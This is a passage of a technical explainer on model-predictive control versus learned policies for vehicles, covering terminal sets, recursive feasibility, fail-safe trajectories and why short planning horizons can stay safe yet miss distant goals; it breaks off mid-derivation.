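# Model-predictive control versus learned policies for safety-constrained vehicles: why a planner with a short horizon can stay safe yet fail to reach a distant goal

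## How a predictive planner and a learned policy each control a vehicle

Model-predictive control (MPC) controls a machine by repeatedly planning a short way into the future. In a vehicle, a computer searches for the sequence of steering, throttle and brake commands over the next few seconds that best meets its objective within the limits its designers have set. It carries out the first command, measures where the vehicle now is, and plans again. A learned policy is instead a function, usually a neural network, that engineers train before the vehicle sets out. On the road, it maps each observation directly to an action.

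A car is driving to an address at the far end of a narrow street when it reaches a broken-down lorry blocking the way. It stops five metres behind the lorry. Just ahead of the car, an empty side street leads round the block to the same address, a drive of 400 metres. A human driver would probably turn into it within a minute. A car under MPC that plans five seconds ahead can stay behind the lorry indefinitely, even though the turn would break no limit and every part of the controller works as designed. Engineers log such a run as a timeout, meaning that the car neither collided nor arrived. Whether a learned policy would do better depends on what each kind of controller computes.

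### State, action and vehicle model

Prediction starts from the *state* $x$, the numbers that, together with future commands, determine what the vehicle does next. For a car at ordinary speed, position $(p_x, p_y)$, heading $\psi$ and speed $v$ are enough. The *action* $u$ is what the controller can set at each moment, here the acceleration $a$ and the steering angle $\delta$ of the front wheels. A *vehicle model* $f$ takes the current state and action and predicts the state one time step later, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$.

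A common choice for $f$ is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, joins them with a rigid bar as long as the wheelbase $L$, and assumes that neither wheel slips sideways. Paden, Čáp and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles*, give its motion, measured at the rear axle, as

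$$\dot p_x = v\cos\psi, \qquad \dot p_y = v\sin\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta,$$

and a planner that commands acceleration adds $\dot v = a$. The dots stand for rates of change. In words: the rear axle moves where the car points, and the heading swings round faster at higher speed and at a sharper steering angle. Multiplying each rate by the length of a time step and adding the result to the current value (Euler's method) turns these equations into $f$.

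The car behind the lorry cannot change its heading while stationary or slide sideways, so it has to roll along an arc. In *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues tested a Hyundai saloon with a wheelbase of 2.84 metres and a steering limit of 37 degrees. The equations give its tightest arc a radius of about 3.8 metres.

The kinematic model's no-slip assumption fails at high lateral acceleration. According to *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018), the model holds while lateral acceleration stays under half of $\mu g$, the friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration. On dry asphalt, with $\mu$ near 1, that allows roughly 16 m/s round a bend of 50-metre radius. Kong and colleagues compared predictions with a real drive on a winding test track at an average of 13.8 m/s. Predicting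 0.8 seconds ahead in steps of 200 milliseconds, the kinematic model missed the car's true position by 0.33 metres on average, against 0.31 metres for a model that includes tyre forces. The kinematic model needs less computation, and it still works at walking pace, where tyre models divide by a speed close to zero. *ZipMPC* (2025) includes a version that measures position along the track instead of on a map, and describes it as mainly useful at low to medium speeds.

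### The planning problem and one cycle of it

A plan consists of $N$ actions and the states they lead to. $N$ is the *horizon*, and multiplying it by the step length gives the time that the plan covers. In slightly simplified notation, the problem that Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, set out is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + \hat V(x_N)$$

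$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = x(t), \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \quad h(x_k,u_k)\ge 0, \quad x_N\in\mathcal X_f .$$

The *stage cost* $\ell$ is the charge for each step of the plan. Very often it penalises distance from a reference, for example

$$\ell(x_k,u_k) = (x_k-x_k^{\text{ref}})^\top Q\,(x_k-x_k^{\text{ref}}) + u_k^\top R\,u_k,$$

where the matrices $Q$ and $R$ hold the weights that engineers tune. Reiter and colleagues call this tracking MPC. Economic MPC instead charges directly for something the operator cares about, such as time or energy.

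The function $h$ expresses the *constraints*. For example, it might be the gap to the lorry minus half a metre, which must never go negative. A hard constraint rules out every plan that breaks it, while a soft constraint allows such plans but penalises them. Engineers often soften constraints because the solver can't return a plan if none satisfies all the hard ones.

The two remaining parts of the planning problem account for what happens after the plan ends. The *terminal cost* $\hat V(x_N)$ depends on the plan's final state and ideally equals the total cost the vehicle will accumulate from that state onward. Designers often set it to zero. The *terminal set* $\mathcal X_f$ contains states from which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still clear of traffic. Requiring the plan to end in this set helps ensure recursive feasibility, which means that if a valid plan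 exists now, another will exist at the next step.

In the controller that Kong and colleagues built, each cycle starts with the car's current state, measured by satellite positioning and inertial sensors. The solver then plans eight actions of 200 milliseconds each, so the plan covers 1.6 seconds, or 24 metres at 15 m/s. The cost function penalizes distance from a reference path, large commands and abrupt changes between commands. The constraints limit the steering angle and its rate of change, and keep acceleration between −1.5 and 1 m/s². The car applies only one of the eight actions. A tenth of a second later, new measurements replace the predicted state, and the solver computes a new plan that extends slightly further down the road.

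Replanning corrects much of the model's error, but not all of it. On a winding reference path, the car deviated from it by an average of 0.41 metres at 10 m/s and 1.08 metres at 15 m/s, because the tyres slipped and the car ran wider than predicted. The optimisation included no obstacles or terminal set, and its only information about the road's course came from the reference path.

### Two ways to solve it

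Gradient-based solvers start with a guess, typically the previous plan shifted by one step, and improve it using the derivatives of the cost and constraints. Sequential quadratic programming, a widely used type, approximates the problem near the current guess with one that has a quadratic cost and linear constraints, solves it, uses the solution as the next guess and repeats. When time is short, a controller may do this only once per cycle. According to Reiter and colleagues, the computation typically grows only about in proportion to the horizon. The model, cost and constraints must be suitable for differentiation, and unless the problem is convex, the search generally ends at a *local optimum*, a plan that no small change improves, although a very different plan might have a lower cost.

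Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) needs no derivatives. It adds random noise to the last plan to make a large number of variants, often thousands, simulates every one with the vehicle model, and totals the cost $C_s$ of each variant $s$. The new plan is a weighted average of the variants, with weights

$$w_s = \frac{\exp(-C_s/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(-C_j/\lambda)} .$$

Full versions also include a term for control effort. A small $\lambda$ gives almost all the weight to the lowest-cost variant, while a large $\lambda$ weights all variants nearly equally. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) showed in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* that exponential weighting gives the distribution over command sequences that minimises expected cost plus a penalty for departing from a base distribution.

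Because MPPI only simulates trajectories, its cost function can be discontinuous, for instance at the edge of a track. But it can handle limits on the state only by penalizing violations or discarding the samples that violate them. Reiter and colleagues also warn that sampling methods scale poorly to longer horizons.

### The problem without a horizon

Nothing about a journey ends after five seconds. The problem that engineers would solve if they could has no cut-off:

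$$V^*(x) = \min_{u_0,u_1,\dots}\; \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \ell(x_k,u_k), \qquad x_0 = x,$$

with the same model and constraints. $V^*$ is the optimal *cost-to-go*, also called the *value function*: the total future cost from state $x$ if the vehicle acts as well as possible from there on. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and below 1 it makes later costs count for less. Where chance plays a part, an average over outcomes replaces the plain sum. The value function satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

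$$V^*(x) = \min_u \big[\, \ell(x,u) + \gamma\, V^*(f(x,u)) \,\big],$$

which equates the best total from here with the cost of one step plus the best total from wherever that step leads.

For the car behind the lorry, $V^*$ accounts for the whole 400-metre detour through to arrival. With $V^*$, a controller could drive optimally by planning one step ahead and picking the action that minimises the bracketed expression. Applying the Bellman equation $N$ times, with $\gamma = 1$, yields the MPC problem above with $\hat V = V^*$, so the length of the horizon would make no difference if the terminal cost were exact. A longer horizon can compensate for a poor terminal cost by making it matter less, but every added step takes computing time.

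A table of $V^*$ quickly becomes too large to be practical. With 100 values for each of the four state variables, it already has 100 million entries, and adding a second moving car with four variables of its own multiplies that number by 100 million. MPC avoids building the table by solving the problem only from the current state and only for $N$ steps, while learning methods fit a function to the states encountered in training.

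### How training produces a policy

In reinforcement learning a policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, drives many times over, usually in simulation, and the training program records what each step cost. *Temporal-difference* learning keeps a running estimate $V$ of the policy's cost-to-go. After a step from $x$ to $x^+$ it applies the correction

$$V(x) \leftarrow V(x) + \alpha\,\big[\, \ell(x,u) + \gamma V(x^+) - V(x) \,\big],$$

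where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the amount by which the estimate fails to match the cost just paid plus the estimate at the next state. Over many repetitions these corrections carry the consequences of an arrival, or of a long wait, back to the decisions that led there. *Policy-gradient* methods change $\theta$ directly, in the direction that lowers the expected total cost. *Actor–critic* methods combine the two, using a learned value function (the critic) to score the actions of the policy (the actor). Much of this literature maximises rewards where control engineers minimise costs, which only flips the sign.

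Imitation learning can train a policy without a cost function. Engineers record pairs of states and actions $(x_i,u_i)$ from an expert, either a human driver or an MPC controller too slow to use on the road, and fit the policy $\pi_\theta$ to them. The simplest form of training minimises $\sum_i \lVert \pi_\theta(x_i)-u_i\rVert^2$. If the recorded drivers turned into side streets when something blocked the way, the policy may do the same without computing where the side street leads.

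MPC therefore does most of its computation in every control cycle on the road, while a learned policy needs a great deal in training but then runs quickly. Reiter and colleagues compare the practical consequences. An engineer can lower an MPC controller's speed limit by editing one constraint, and the change takes effect in the next plan. A learned policy generally needs retraining for such a change, and it can behave poorly in situations unlike those in its training. MPC handles constraints as part of the optimisation, though any guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. However, a network can take raw camera images as input, whereas gradient-based MPC needs an estimate of a physically meaningful state.

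### The layers above the planner

A horizon of a few seconds makes more sense when another part of the system plans the route. Paden and colleagues describe four layers of decision-making in a typical self-driving car. *Route planning* treats the road network as a weighted graph and finds the path to the destination with the lowest total weight. After some preprocessing, good algorithms do this for a whole continent in milliseconds. The *behavioural layer* takes the resulting waypoints and chooses a manoeuvre, such as following the lane, changing lanes or stopping at a line. *Motion planning* turns the manoeuvre into a path or trajectory that the car can follow without hitting anything the sensors have detected. *Feedback control* then works the steering, throttle and brakes to follow that path and correct errors. MPC can serve as the motion planner, the feedback controller, or both.

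The top planning layer handles distant goals. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) assigns long-term objectives to route planning and local ones to motion planning, and the *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) likewise describes a motion planner that designs its trajectory over a short horizon. In the architecture in *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), the behaviour module picks a pose about five seconds ahead on the chosen path and a target speed for that pose, and the motion planner plans only as far as that pose.

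In the blocked street, the waypoints of such a car run through the lorry. The behavioural layer commands a stop, and the planner stops the car. The route layer plans a detour only if it receives information that the street is closed. It is not obvious which layer has failed, and Paden and colleagues remark that the boundaries between layers are blurred in practice.

Williams and colleagues object to layering for a different reason, which is that a path planner with a coarse model of the vehicle's dynamics may produce a path the car cannot follow, or reject an aggressive one that it could. Their MPPI controller plans and tracks in a single optimisation, though they demonstrated it on a closed circuit, where there is no route to choose. *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018), which documents a small test vehicle running MPPI on a track at Georgia Tech, reports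 that the controller used no terminal cost. Omitting it was probably harmless on a loop, where forward is always the right direction, but would be less so in a city.

### From refineries to roads

Chemical plants and oil refineries have used MPC since the 1980s. Their processes change slowly enough for a solver to finish in time, but a car's motion on ice changes too quickly. Researchers working with Ford began to study MPC for vehicles in the early 2000s. *MPC-Based Approach to Active Steering for Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Borrelli, Falcone and colleagues, 2005) applied it to active steering, in which the computer sets the front-wheel angle.

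*Predictive Active Steering Control for Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Falcone, Borrelli and colleagues, 2007) reports road tests in which a two-tonne passenger car swerved into the next lane and back on snow and ice, replanning every 50 milliseconds. With a full nonlinear model, the car managed the manoeuvre at 7 m/s. At 10 m/s it skidded because the solver hit its iteration limit before it found a usable plan. Higher speeds required longer horizons, which needed more computation than the hardware could deliver. The team therefore replaced the nonlinear model with a linear approximation, refreshed in every cycle, and added a soft limit on how far the front tyre could slip. That version stabilised the car at up to 21 m/s. Its horizon was 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, and it took the desired trajectory as given.

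A year later, the same group added a second MPC above the first. In *A Hierarchical Model Predictive Control Framework for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, by Falcone, Borrelli and colleagues, the upper controller treats the car as a point mass and plans 15 steps of 0.3 seconds, or 4.5 seconds ahead. The lower controller uses a detailed tyre model to steer along the planned path. In simulation, the two controllers performed the lane changes on snow at 70 km/h. Even the upper controller had to be given a desired path to start from.

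Faster hardware later made more methods practical. The MPPI controller of Williams and colleagues replanned 40 times a second on a graphics processor and drove a one-fifth-scale vehicle for more than 100 kilometres, over 1,700 laps of a dirt track. *GPU-Accelerated Barrier-Rate Guided MPPI Control for Tractor-Trailer Systems* (2025) applies the same family of methods to articulated vehicles. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues, 2026) simulates a care robot that delivers medication and meals. A symbolic planner chooses and orders the robot's tasks, and MPC handles only the movement each task requires.

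## Why a short horizon can be enough for safety

Because a vehicle can stop, a plan only a few seconds long can show that the vehicle will always have a way to avoid a collision, though it usually can't show that the vehicle will reach its goal.

A car travelling at $v = 15$ m/s that can brake at $b = 5$ m/s² needs $v/b = 3$ seconds and $v^2/(2b) = 22.5$ metres to stop. If its planner finds a three-second plan that avoids collisions and ends with the car stopped in a place that will stay free, nothing after that needs checking, because the car can stay there indefinitely. This is true however far away the destination is. A three-second plan can't guarantee arrival in the same way. The 400-metre detour round the blocked street takes almost 27 seconds even at a steady 15 m/s, so no three-second plan can contain it.

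### Inevitable collision states and invariant sets

A car can be clear of every obstacle and still be certain to crash. If it is travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres from a wall across the whole road, full braking at 5 m/s² only reduces the impact speed to 5 m/s. The car is in an *inevitable collision state*, meaning that every sequence of actions available to it ends in a collision. When steering cannot help, this happens if $0 \le d < v^2/(2b)$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ is the speed and $b$ is the maximum braking deceleration. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses the same braking example to distinguish states that are collision-free now from those in which the vehicle can avoid collision forever, which make up the *maximal safe set*.

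A planner that checks distances only within its horizon can drive into an inevitable collision state without breaking any constraint. For example, a car might approach a wall at 15 m/s with a one-second horizon and a cost function that rewards keeping up speed. Continuing at 15 m/s passes every check until the wall is 15 metres away. Even if the car then brakes fully, it hits the wall at 8.7 m/s. By the time the solver finds no valid plan, the collision is already unavoidable.

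A longer horizon reduces this risk. However, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, point out that engineers generally cannot know how long is long enough, and that the answer may take too much computing time anyway. The standard remedy is to restrict where the plan may end. A terminal set $\mathcal X_f$ is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the vehicle in it:

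$$\text{for every } x\in\mathcal X_f \text{ there is a } u \text{ with } h(x,u)\ge 0 \text{ and } f(x,u)\in\mathcal X_f .$$

The simplest case is a car stopped clear of fixed obstacles, since keeping the brakes on leaves its state unchanged. A much larger invariant set contains every state with $d \ge v^2/(2b)$. Under full braking, the distance $d$ and the braking distance $v^2/(2b)$ both shrink at the rate $v$, so the margin between them stays constant and the car never leaves the set. More generally, Lunardi and colleagues note that the states from which a system can come to rest within a given number of steps without breaking a constraint always form an invariant set.

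The size of the terminal set affects how fast the vehicle can go. If every plan must end at standstill, a one-second horizon limits the car to about 5 m/s, because it could not stop within a second from a higher speed. With a larger set that includes moving states with enough room to brake, a one-second plan may end at 15 m/s as long as 22.5 metres of free road remain beyond it. The car can then drive fast and safely with a short horizon, provided that someone can compute the set. The calculation takes one line for a wall and a straight road, but it is often impossible to do exactly for a car with nonlinear dynamics among irregular obstacles.

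### Recursive feasibility, step by step

An invariant terminal set gives the planner recursive feasibility. To see why, suppose the current plan has actions $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ and predicted states $x_0,\dots,x_N$, satisfies every constraint, and ends with $x_N$ in the terminal set $\mathcal X_f$.

1. The car applies $u_0$ and, if the model is exact, reaches $x_1$.
2. Drop $u_0$ from the plan. The remaining actions $u_1,\dots,u_{N-1}$ lead from $x_1$ to $x_N$ through states that the old plan has already checked.
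3. Because $\mathcal X_f$ is control invariant, some permitted action $\kappa(x_N)$ keeps the car in it. Append that action.

The result is a new plan of the original length,

$$(u_1,\;u_2,\;\dots,\;u_{N-1},\;\kappa(x_N)),$$

which satisfies every constraint and again ends in $\mathcal X_f$. A valid plan therefore exists at the next step, and by the same reasoning at every step after that. If the old plan ended at standstill, the appended action is simply to keep the brakes on.

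This shifted plan shows that the solver has at least one option, but the car does not have to carry it out. On an open road with a four-second horizon, a plan might consist of one second of driving followed by three seconds of braking. By the next cycle the sensors have detected a little more free road, so the solver can postpone the braking and the car keeps driving. The planned stop makes the car's motion safe even though the car never carries it out.

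The proof doesn't use the cost function or the goal, so it holds for any destination but doesn't show that the vehicle will reach it. For the car behind the lorry, staying put is a valid plan in every cycle, so recursive feasibility holds indefinitely even if the car never moves.

A three-second horizon is slightly too short for the car to keep travelling at 15 m/s. The car needs three seconds to stop, so a plan that must end at standstill would have to begin braking at once. *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments* (2017) includes a theorem that a plan must last at least as long as the stopping time plus the time until the next plan is ready. If the car replans every half second, each plan must cover 3.5 seconds and 30 metres. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019) adds a minimum sensor range, since a planner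 cannot certify road that the sensors have not detected. Moving traffic increases that range considerably, because an oncoming car at 15 m/s covers another 45 metres while the first one is stopping.

### Keeping a stopping plan in reserve

Many driving systems apply the same idea without requiring the intended plan to end with the car stopped. They compute two trajectories, the intended one and a *fail-safe trajectory* that brings the car to a safe stop. The two must be identical only until the next planning step.

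*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the procedure. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory. In each cycle, the planner looks for a desirable trajectory that leaves a fail-safe manoeuvre available at the next step. If it finds one, the car follows it. If not, the car switches to the fail-safe trajectory verified in the previous cycle. By induction, the car always has a fail-safe manoeuvre available.

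The prediction must cover the time the car needs to reach the safe state, so more comfortable braking requires a longer prediction. The 2018 method uses a fail-safe deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise. Stopping from 15 m/s then takes 3.75 seconds and about 28 metres. At a gentler 2 m/s², it would take 7.5 seconds and 56 metres, and in that time the possible movements of other road users cover so much of the road that the car may rarely find a plan it can verify.

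*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every behaviour module, whatever manoeuvre it handles, to supply both trajectories. A separate verifier checks that the fail-safe one avoids every place other road users could occupy in the worst case. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same induction for streets where parked vehicles or buildings may hide other traffic. The car acts on a "hopeful" plan only if a safe fallback exists at the next step for every state the other road users could reach. The safety argument requires that the car start with a safe plan and that the calculation of where others can go be exact or an overestimate.

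### What the proof assumes

Reiter and colleagues caution that the guarantee is only as reliable as the model. If the road is icy and the tyres can slow the car at only 2 m/s² instead of 5, the car needs 56 metres to stop, and it will hit the wall if it follows a plan that assumes it can stop in 22.5 metres.

Smaller errors matter too, because step 1 of the proof assumes the car reaches exactly $x_1$. A real car ends up nearby, and the shifted plan may then pass a few centimetres too close to an obstacle. Robust MPC assumes a bound on the disturbance, keeps a margin at least as large as the error the disturbance can cause, and uses a terminal set that stays invariant for every disturbance within the bound. *Safe Trajectory Synthesis* takes a related approach, computing in advance everywhere the car could be while following each candidate trajectory with a limited tracking error. The guarantee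 no longer holds if a disturbance exceeds the assumed limit, but a generous limit makes the car more cautious than it usually needs to be.

The motion of other road users is harder to bound. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proves recursive feasibility among human-driven vehicles by shifting the old plan, much as above. For each vehicle, its method learns a range of likely control inputs and computes every position those inputs could lead to. The proof works because a newer prediction for a given moment always lies inside the older one, so space that the old plan relied on remains free. Human drivers do not guarantee the conditions this requires. They must stay within the learned range, and, for a planner with a fixed, moving horizon, the predicted sets must not be updated within the length of one plan.

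Derajić describes a similar problem for robots that discover their surroundings as they move. Each new observation changes the terminal set, so a plan that ended inside the previous set may end outside the new one. To keep the robot safe, the two sets must be compatible as well as individually invariant, and any obstacle still out of view must be far enough away for the robot to avoid it once it appears.

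A stopped car is also not necessarily safe, since it may be on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) therefore proves a weaker property called *passive safety*, which means that the robot can always come to a full stop before contact. If everything that moves obeys the same rule, there are no collisions. If someone else is careless, the robot may still be hit, but it will be stationary and add no speed of its own to the impact. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre may even provoke a collision when others do not behave as the rules expect. Hard braking in front of a tailgating driver is an obvious example. For a car in traffic, the "permanently free place" at the end of the plan usually means a place where a stationary car would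 not be at fault.

The constraints also have to be hard. Lunardi and colleagues note that softening the terminal constraint removes the guarantee, because the vehicle may then leave the safe set and later reach a state where a violation is unavoidable. MPPI has the same weakness if it handles collisions only through penalties. Even a hard constraint usually applies only at sampled instants. At 15 m/s with steps of 0.2 seconds, the car moves three metres between checks, so a planned path can pass through a narrow post undetected unless the designer adds a margin or checks the path in between.

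Finally, the proof shows that a valid plan exists, but the solver may not find it in time, as the skid in Falcone and colleagues' snow tests showed. The assumption that it will is the easiest to repair, because the controller can store the shifted plan and execute it whenever the solver returns nothing better. A fail-safe trajectory is essentially a stored plan of this kind.

An assessor can therefore infer very little about a controller's safety from the fact that it uses MPC. Kong and colleagues' controller had neither obstacle constraints nor a terminal set, and the MPC that Rahmani and colleagues tested at an intersection had no hard collision constraint. The assessor also needs to know what the controller's constraints are, where its plans must end, and what it does when the solver fails.

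### Learning the terminal set

Since exact invariant sets are so hard to compute, several groups train neural networks to approximate them. The most detailed evidence for mobile robots comes from Derajić's work, which uses a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to produce the training data. Let $c(x)$ be the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle, negative if they overlap. The method computes a safety value

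$$V_s(x)=\max_{u(\cdot)}\;\min_{\tau\ge 0}\; c(x(\tau)),$$

which is the smallest distance that will ever occur if the robot takes the best evasive action. It measures clearance, so it is not the cost-to-go. For the car approaching a wall at 15 m/s, it equals $d - 22.5$ metres: 7.5 metres when the wall is 30 metres away, and minus 2.5 when it is 20 metres away. States where $V_s \ge 0$ form the maximal safe set.

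Computing $V_s$ on a grid took about one second per scene for a robot with three state variables, but the planner needed a new answer every tenth of a second. *Learning Maximal Safe Sets Using Hypernetworks for MPC-based Local Trajectory Planning* (Derajić, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) replaced that computation with two networks. The large network, with about 4.8 million parameters, takes a map of distances to nearby obstacles and outputs the 3,601 weights of the small one, which estimates $V_s$ for any state. The planner requires this estimate to be non-negative at the end of its plan. The large network runs once per cycle, in about 2 milliseconds, and only the small one is evaluated inside the optimisation. With a single large network there instead, each solution took 1.6 seconds, compared with about 5.5 milliseconds for the two-network design.

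The training set contained 20,000 distance maps from a simulated warehouse. Training weighted errors near the boundary between safe and unsafe states up to about 1,000 times as heavily as errors far from it. With this weighting, 1.6% of states were unsafe but classified as safe, compared with 2.0% with ordinary squared error.

The team then tested the planner on a delivery robot that drove at a constant 0.5 m/s and had a minimum turning radius of two metres. The planner could not make the robot brake, so the robot might have to circle to stay safe indefinitely. It had to reach a waypoint beyond a set of fixed obstacles, which were arranged in ten different ways. The two comparison planners used the same cost function and model. One required only that the robot stay clear of obstacles during the plan, and the other also limited how quickly the robot could approach them. The table gives the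 percentage of successful runs.

| Constraint used by the planner | 0.5 s horizon | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance only | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Distance and rate of approach | 0 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Distance and learned terminal set | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With ten runs per entry, the differences at three seconds could easily be chance. The difference at half a second is too large to easily be chance, and it fits the theory that a good terminal set matters most when the horizon is short. In simulation, with 100 runs per setting, the learned set raised the success rate by up to 52 percentage points over the better comparison planner.

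Moving obstacles need different treatment because a stopped robot may still be in their way. *Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* (Derajić, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2025) predicts obstacles' motion at constant velocity and computes the robot's distance from them at the end of the plan. A neural network then estimates how much to subtract from that distance to account for the robot's limited ability to avoid them. The result is an estimate of $V_s$, which can never exceed the original distance because the network's output cannot be negative. The constraint therefore rules out any final state inside a predicted obstacle, even if the network is inaccurate, but it can still allow a state from which a collision is inevitable.

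In tests of a real robot with a one-second horizon, people deliberately walked across the robot's path. The new planner succeeded in all ten trials, compared with four for the distance-only planner and seven each for two other methods. It was also slightly quicker, averaging 12.8 seconds per run compared with 13.0 to 14.7 for the others. It succeeded less often in simulation, where, Derajić reports, the robot had to travel 15 metres among six obstacles moving at 1 m/s, twice its own top speed. Over 100 scenarios, the new planner's success rate rose from 76% with a half-second horizon to 82% with a three-second horizon, while the distance-only planner's rose from 33% to 74%. These figures do not measure safety alone, because a failure could be a collision or a timeout.

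None of this is a proof. Derajić states that the recursive feasibility argument does not carry over to the learned sets, because the network can err in the unsafe direction and the set changes with every observation. Making the set smaller does not fully solve the problem. Lunardi and colleagues point out that a set inside the maximal safe set need not be invariant, because the only safe continuation from one of its states may pass through states that the approximation left out.

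Their own approach relaxes the requirements on the set. They allow the system to leave it for a limited number of steps, provided that it can return, and they apply the constraint at different points along the plan instead of only at the end. They prove that this still gives recursive feasibility under suitable conditions on the set. They also show that a planner that loses feasibility can sometimes abort safely, if the set lies inside a suitable invariant set. In simulations of a six-joint robot arm, their controllers violated fewer constraints than existing methods. It remains difficult to verify whether real learned sets meet the conditions, and a fixed robot arm is easier to keep safe than a car in traffic.

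Even an exact terminal set would only rule out final states from which the robot cannot stay safe, leaving the choice among safe routes open. Derajić notes that a local planner may rate passing an obstacle on the left and on the right equally, even when one side leads to a dead end just beyond its view.

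## Why a short horizon can hide the way to the goal

A terminal set rules out plans that end in danger. Among the remaining plans, the planner picks the one that scores best on its objective function, which it evaluates only as far as the horizon. When a detour scores worse at first and better later, a short horizon can include most of the loss and little of the gain.

### Horizon myopia

Leave out the terminal cost for now, and let $V_N(x)$ be the lowest total stage cost that any permitted plan of $N$ steps can achieve from state $x$. Let $\mu_N(x)$ be the first action of that plan. *Horizon myopia* occurs at $x$ if no plan that is optimal without a horizon begins with this action. Without discounting, the condition is

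$$\ell(x,\mu_N(x)) + V^*\big(f(x,\mu_N(x))\big) > V^*(x).$$

By the Bellman equation, the two sides are equal when the first action is optimal. Their difference is the loss from a single myopic action if the vehicle acts optimally afterward. Under MPC, however, the vehicle may repeat the same mistake in every cycle.

The definition takes the cost function as given and assumes the solver finds the true optimum of the short-horizon problem, so it excludes vehicles that stop because the solver returned a poor local optimum. Hatch and Boots, in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, treat the horizon as a fundamental limit of MPC because a horizon that is too short leads to myopic decisions, however good the optimisation.

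Replanning can add to the problem. Grüne and Rantzer (2008), in *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers*, point out that the optimal $N$-step plan uses a different rule at each step, from $\mu_N$ at the first step to $\mu_1$ at the last. A receding-horizon controller applies $\mu_N$ every time because it always replans with $N$ steps ahead. If the plan is to wait now and set off later, the controller may therefore keep waiting and never set off.

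### A wall on a grid

A vehicle starts at $(0,0)$ on a grid, and its goal is $(10,0)$. In each step it waits or moves one cell up, down, left or right. A wall covers every cell at $x=1$ from $y=-6$ to $y=6$. The cost is the sum of the grid distances to the goal (horizontal plus vertical cells, ignoring the wall) from the states after steps 1 to $N$.

The shortest route around the wall goes up seven cells, right ten and down seven, a total of 24 steps. Going below the wall takes just as long. On the way up, the distance to the goal rises from 10 to 17, then falls by one with every step until it reaches zero. Waiting adds a penalty of 10 per step.

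| Horizon $N$ | Cost of waiting | Cost of the detour so far |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 70 | 98 |
| 14 | 140 | 189 |
| 23 | 230 | 234 |
| 24 | 240 | 234 |

At $N=23$ the detour costs 4 more than waiting, and at $N=24$ it costs 6 less. At shorter horizons, no other plan has a lower cost than waiting, because every cell on the near side of the wall is at least 10 from the goal. So the planner waits at every horizon from 1 to 23, and each wait adds 10 to the vehicle's total cost. With $N=24$ the vehicle starts the detour and continues, because from $(0,1)$ the rest of the detour costs 223, while turning back and waiting costs 240.

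One step is enough for safety here, since the vehicle can stay in any free cell.

The horizon the planner needs depends on the vehicle's position. From $(0,6)$, one cell short of the corner, a planner with a horizon of 12 steps or fewer still drives the vehicle back to the middle of the wall. Over 12 steps, the total cost is 135 for going back and 138 for going round. Over 13 steps, it is 145 for going back and 143 for going round, so the planner goes round.

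The horizon needed depends even more on the obstacle. If a detour first raises the distance to the goal by $h$ cells, its total cost is $h^2$ higher than that of waiting by the time the distance returns to its starting value. Here $h$ is 7, so the excess is 49, which then shrinks by 1, 2, 3 and so on with each successive step. If the wall instead ran from $y=-13$ to $y=13$, $h$ would be 14 and the excess 196. The detour would then take 38 steps, but the planner would need a horizon of 53 before it started. At horizons from 38 to 52, the plan could include the entire journey, but the planner would still wait because the vehicle would not spend enough time at the goal within the horizon to offset the excess.

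The horizon the planner needs depends on its objective as well as on the wall. If only the distance to the goal at the end of the plan matters, a horizon of 15 steps is enough for the original wall, because the distance is 9 after 15 steps of the detour. If the planner instead scores the final state by the exact length of the remaining path, one step is enough, because 23 cells remain after a move up and 24 after a wait.

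That last version drops the summed distances. If we kept them and added the path length, moving and waiting would tie at $N=1$, with $11+23$ for moving and $10+24$ for waiting. The terminal cost that matches summed distances is the sum of the distances still to come, which is 223 from the next cell and 234 from the start. Moving then totals $11+223=234$ and waiting $10+234=244$, so the planner moves.

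### How long is long enough

Counting cells works for one wall. For vehicles in general, there is a body of theory on MPC without terminal costs or terminal sets, and it starts from a weakened form of the Bellman equation. Suppose that for some number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and for every state,

$$V_N(x) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\ell(x,\mu_N(x)) + V_N\big(f(x,\mu_N(x))\big).$$

In words, each step must reduce the planner's own total by at least a fraction $\alpha$ of what the step cost. Add up this inequality along the vehicle's whole drive, and the values of $V_N$ at all the intermediate states cancel. What remains is

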